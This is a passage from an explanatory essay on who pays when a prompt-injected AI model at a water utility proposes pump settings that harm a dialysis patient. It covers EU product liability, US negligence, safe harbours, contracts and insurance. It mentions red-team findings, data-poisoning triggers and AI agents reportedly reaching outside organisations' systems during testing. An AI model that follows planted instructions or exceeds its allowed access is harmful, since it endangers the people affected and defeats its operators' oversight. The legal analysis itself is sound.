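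Courts also consider "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes the product is defective. Breaking a voluntary standard such as ETSI's creates no such presumption. The Cyber Resilience Act's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities will be mandatory from December 2027. Under a strict reading of "exploitable", a victim could then show a breach with the red team's report alone.

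Compliance gives the manufacturer much less protection. The manufacturer escapes liability only if obeying the law caused the defect, and no law requires a pump system to accept commands from unauthorized people.

### Getting the evidence

A dialysis patient could hardly prove alone what went wrong inside a language model. Under the directive, once the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the integrator to hand over relevant documents, including summaries the integrator must write for the case. Judges can protect trade secrets, but the order could still cover the red team's results, the record of that night's proposals and the assurance case with its list of unresolved doubts.

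If the integrator doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If it complies but the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the patient has to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the injury. The preamble gives AI as an example and adds that the claimant needn't explain how the system works. The integrator can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

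Good records can therefore hurt a careful company, because an integrator that ran a thorough red-team test has a file showing that the attack worked, while one that ran no test has nothing to disclose. Avoiding testing would still be a poor strategy, since liability doesn't depend on what the company knew and a company with no records will find it hard to rebut a presumption.

### The defence for undiscoverable defects

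Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a manufacturer can't rely on its own ignorance.

The defence almost certainly fails for prompt injection. It covers only flaws that nobody could have discovered, and security agencies have published warnings about prompt injection, which the utility's own testers had exploited. Musser and colleagues warned that flaws in AI models may be beyond repair, but a manufacturer that knows about a flaw can't use the defence just because it can't repair it.

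The defect is the model's general weakness, which many different sentences can exploit. The integrator might argue that nobody could have predicted the particular sentence that caused the harm, but that can't excuse deploying a model whose general weakness everyone knew about.

Data poisoning is a better candidate for the defence. If an attacker hid a trigger phrase in the model's training data, the best available tests might not have found it. A court would then have to decide whether the defect was that trigger or the model's general vulnerability to poisoning, which researchers have known about for years. Countries can restrict the defence, or keep excluding it if their law already did. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists this defence among the points on which national drafts already differ.

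### The attacker's share of the blame

If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim the full amount. The preamble gives the example of an attacker who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The rule also covers careless third parties, so the engineer's mistake doesn't reduce what the integrator owes the patient. The integrator can try to recover some of the money from the utility afterwards under national law.

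Only the victim's own fault can reduce the payment. The preamble mentions people who neglect to install a security update, but a patient connected to a dialysis machine has little opportunity for that kind of negligence.

### Claims that depend on fault

The bakery has to rely on ordinary national law, and so does the patient when claiming against the utility. In England and Wales, a water company is generally liable for damage from a burst main even if it was not careless, and Germany has a similar rule but caps the amount. But if the hospital lost water pressure, the patient would usually have to prove that the utility was at fault.

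The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the bakery has to prove fault using whatever documents its national courts let it obtain.

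The question of liability returned this autumn after AI agents reportedly accessed outside organisations' systems during testing. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses renewed calls for liability rules with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, while the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, maintains that the AI Act is sufficient. Under the Act, authorities can fine a supplier that breaks the rules, but the money goes to them rather than to whoever was harmed.

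### Negligence in the United States

In the United States, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes lawsuits under existing law as a key route to compensation while Congress is slow to act. The most general claim is negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. A well-known test comes from a 1947 case about a drifting barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent, or

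B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is its size.

The utility could have bought limits that vary with the hour and with conditions at neighbouring stations. Suppose these limits cost $20,000 a year and would prevent nearly all the harm. In the invented example, 0.1 dangerous settings reach the pumps each year. If each does $100,000 of damage, the expected loss is $10,000 a year, and on that damage alone, leaving out the limits looks reasonable. But 1 dangerous setting in 100 also kills somebody. If a life is valued at $13 million, roughly the figure that US transport officials use, deaths add $13,000 a year. The expected loss is then $23,000, more than the limits cost, so the utility was negligent. If attacks rose eightfold, its negligence would be indisputable.

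Juries rarely see the calculation set out like this, but it shows how a documented flaw affects a case. The utility can't say that the harm was unforeseeable, because its own testers foresaw it. It also can't easily argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation, because American courts generally reject that argument when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

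The patient could still receive less than full compensation. Some states let a jury assign part of the blame to an absent attacker, which reduces what the other defendants pay. Many protect public bodies through immunity or caps on damages. In *Moch v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), New York's highest court held that a private water company was not liable to a warehouse owner whose building burned down because the hydrants had too little pressure. A patient's claim is different, but the utility's lawyers would cite the case.

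In California, a state law known as AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the website Humanoid Liability. They can still argue that they took ordinary care or that the AI didn't cause the injury.

### Suing the suppliers

American product liability law overlaps with Europe's, but whether software counts as a product is less certain in the United States. Courts are starting to treat AI systems as products, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed.

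In many states, a victim who sues over a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. This favours the model developer, because nobody sells a language model that resists every planted instruction, but it hurts the integrator, because the same model with better limits would have been a reasonable alternative. A supplier of a sound component is also generally not liable for a bad design that somebody else built around it, unless the supplier took a substantial part in that design.

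The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would define AI systems as products. Its text on congress.wiki keeps the reasonable-alternative test but makes an exception for "manifestly unreasonable" designs. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that operators could be liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse, but could ask a court to drop them from the case if the developer was available and solvent.

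### Why meeting a standard is not immunity

If the utility had followed NIST's guidance and held a security certificate, it could show both to the jury as evidence of reasonable care. The jury could still decide that a careful utility would have done more. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Hardly any tug operators supplied radios, but the court held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

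Courts usually take the same approach to most safety regulations, treating them as a minimum. Breaking one can be enough to prove negligence or a defect, while obeying it is only evidence in the defendant's favour.

The main exception concerns federal approval of medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding review, called premarket approval, blocks most state-law claims that a device should have been safer. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements. In 1996, the court had refused similar protection for devices cleared through a quicker process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. Most AI devices have gone through the quicker process, so a patient harmed by a model that misses tumours can usually still sue its maker.

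States have also created safe harbours, which protect companies that meet stated conditions. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against certain data-breach lawsuits if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. That defence would help the utility if a thief copied its customer records, but not if the hospital lost water. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to companies that substantially follow NIST's AI framework, but only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, so the defence doesn't affect the patient's negligence claim.

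### What the SAFE AI Act would change

The most ambitious liability proposal in Congress is part of the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican. The draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties for violations and that states could adopt stronger protections.

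The patient might not be able to use this. The attacker intended the model to slow the pumps but the developer didn't, so the answer may depend on whose intention counts. The model also only proposed a setting, which the utility's engineer approved. A model that changed pump speeds by itself would fit the description better. The bill covers frontier models, the most advanced ones, so it probably wouldn't apply to a small model made for water companies. If Congress passed the bill, most of its measures would still take 18 months to start.

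Other drafts would divide responsibility differently. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a Senate draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care but also override state AI laws. If the override covered ordinary negligence claims, the patient could lose a claim that courts have recognised for centuries and gain only a new, untested one.

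### Should certified systems get a safe harbour?

The case for a safe harbour from lawsuits is strongest when nobody can remove the flaw. Without one, a utility that meets every standard may still face a ruinous lawsuit, so it might keep an older and worse system because its risks are familiar. A safe harbour would also give companies a reason to pay for certification. It could encourage honesty too, because a developer that fears lawsuits has a reason not to look too closely for flaws. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability after the fact is inadequate on its own and "in certain respects perverse" while society relies on developers to discover the risks of their own models. Ramakrishnan's remedy, however, is for government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work before anyone is harmed.

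Several bills have offered AI developers legal protection in return for disclosure. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes a 2025 bill that would give developers a safe harbour if they disclosed their training data and evaluation methods. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms" that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety and security requirements.

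The Illinois bill might require little of a company. According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, the protocol must describe "whether and how" the developer will use third parties to assess risks. A developer could apparently satisfy that item by writing that it won't use any.

Even a good standard would weaken the incentive to do more than it requires. In the negligence example, the utility has a reason to spend $20,000 on better limits because they prevent $23,000 of expected harm. If a certificate protected it from claims and the standard didn't mention such limits, the utility would save $20,000 by leaving them out, and the patients and neighbours would bear the $23,000. The standard would also be slow to catch up, because certified companies would have little reason to ask for a stricter one and attacks on AI models change much faster than committees can revise standards.

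Giving the company legal certainty would leave the injured patient to bear the losses. Congress addressed this problem in the SAFETY Act of 2002, which covers anti-terrorism products that the Department of Homeland Security has reviewed. After an act of terrorism, the seller's liability is limited to the amount of insurance the department required it to carry. Victims may not recover all their losses, but the insurance provides money to compensate them.

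Opponents of safe harbours want to strengthen liability instead. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm even if they weren't at fault, and would exempt integrators and operators. That would give the companies with the most control over the model a strong incentive to make it robust. But it wouldn't work well for the pumps, because the utility and the integrator control the limiter and need an incentive too.

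The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a frontier developer's proposals for federal law. It sees liability "with no blanket safe harbor" as the part that would give the other obligations consequences, but notes that the developer stated this only as a principle and left others to turn it into a workable rule.

Full protection from liability is hard to justify for the utility's system. Premarket approval of a medical device at least requires a regulator to judge in detail that the device is safe and effective, and no existing AI security certificate involves a comparable judgement. A weaker protection might work, in which courts presume that a certified company took reasonable care but let victims rebut this by showing that it left out a cheap and effective safeguard. The certificate could lapse when somebody published an attack that defeated the system, and the company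 could be required to carry enough insurance to pay the injured whatever the court decided about fault.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive doesn't allow national law to limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, even by capping the amount. A member state that wanted to shield the manufacturers of certified AI systems from these claims would have to persuade the rest of the EU to change the directive.

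### What a contract can shift

Contracts between the utility and its suppliers determine who bears the cost after somebody has paid the victims. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to the fees from the previous 12 months and exclude indirect losses. If the utility pays the integrator $60,000 a year and settles with the patient for $3 million, it could recover at most 2% of the settlement under such a cap.

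Such a cap doesn't bind the patient, who never signed the contract. Under the European directive, the patient can claim the full amount from the integrator. The integrator may then have trouble recovering money from a utility that switched off the limiter, or from a model developer with a cap of its own. The directive also lets a very small software company agree with the manufacturer of the larger product that the manufacturer won't seek reimbursement from it.

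The licence for the underlying model may also forbid its use in critical systems. For example, Meta's policy for its Llama models prohibits using them to operate critical infrastructure. An integrator that ignored such a term would have trouble blaming the model developer, and a utility that didn't read it might learn only after an accident that its supplier didn't have permission to use the model.

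The utility probably can't persuade a large supplier to accept unlimited liability. It could ask for a higher cap on claims for injury, and for no cap if the supplier hides a successful attack or changes the model without notice. The supplier can prevent both of these failures, so it has less reason to refuse. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would go further by voiding any contract between businesses that passes a frontier developer's liability on to others.

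### What insurers cover, exclude and ask for

The utility's insurance may not cover the rest. An ordinary business liability policy pays for injuries and damage to other people's property, and for years most had no wording specific to AI. But many American insurers base their policies on standard wording from the company Verisk, which in January 2026 introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, including one for bodily injury and property damage. The utility's language model is generative AI, so an insurer that had added this exclusion could refuse to pay for the patient's injuries or the flooded basement.

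Cyber insurance might not fill the gap, because it typically covers lost income and the costs of restoring computers and responding to data theft, and often excludes bodily injury and physical damage. Property insurers often exclude or limit damage caused by cyberattacks. If an attacker plants a sentence that leads an AI model to burst a water main, the incident is a cyberattack, an AI failure and a flood, and each insurer can argue that another should pay.

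Since 2023, the Lloyd's insurance market in London has also required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. An attack on one town's pumps would probably not be serious enough to be excluded, but the same sentence sent to 100 utilities by a hostile government might be. Insurers have good reason to fear such an attack, because premiums that would cover 100 unrelated accidents may not cover that many claims from a single night, which could bankrupt them.

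Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has offered a policy since 2018 that pays if a model performs worse than its supplier promised, and insurers at Lloyd's began selling a similar product, developed by the company Armilla, in 2025. These policies are better suited to a model that gradually becomes less accurate than to one with a known flaw, because a model that resists 99% of attacks both in testing and in use is still performing as promised when an attack succeeds.

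Insurers also want evidence before they offer cover. Cyber insurers commonly ask about backups, software updates and multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. This could become a useful form of private regulation, because an insurer loses money if its standard is too weak. But Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, warn against expecting too much from it. Insurers also have little data on attacks against AI models for setting prices.

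The utility must answer an insurer's questions accurately. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a customer's cyber policy because the customer had wrongly stated how it used multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to give up the policy. A utility that writes "an engineer reviews every proposal" when the engineer approves most of them unread takes a similar risk. The utility should disclose the red team's results and ask the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy still pays if one of those attacks succeeds and somebody is hurt.
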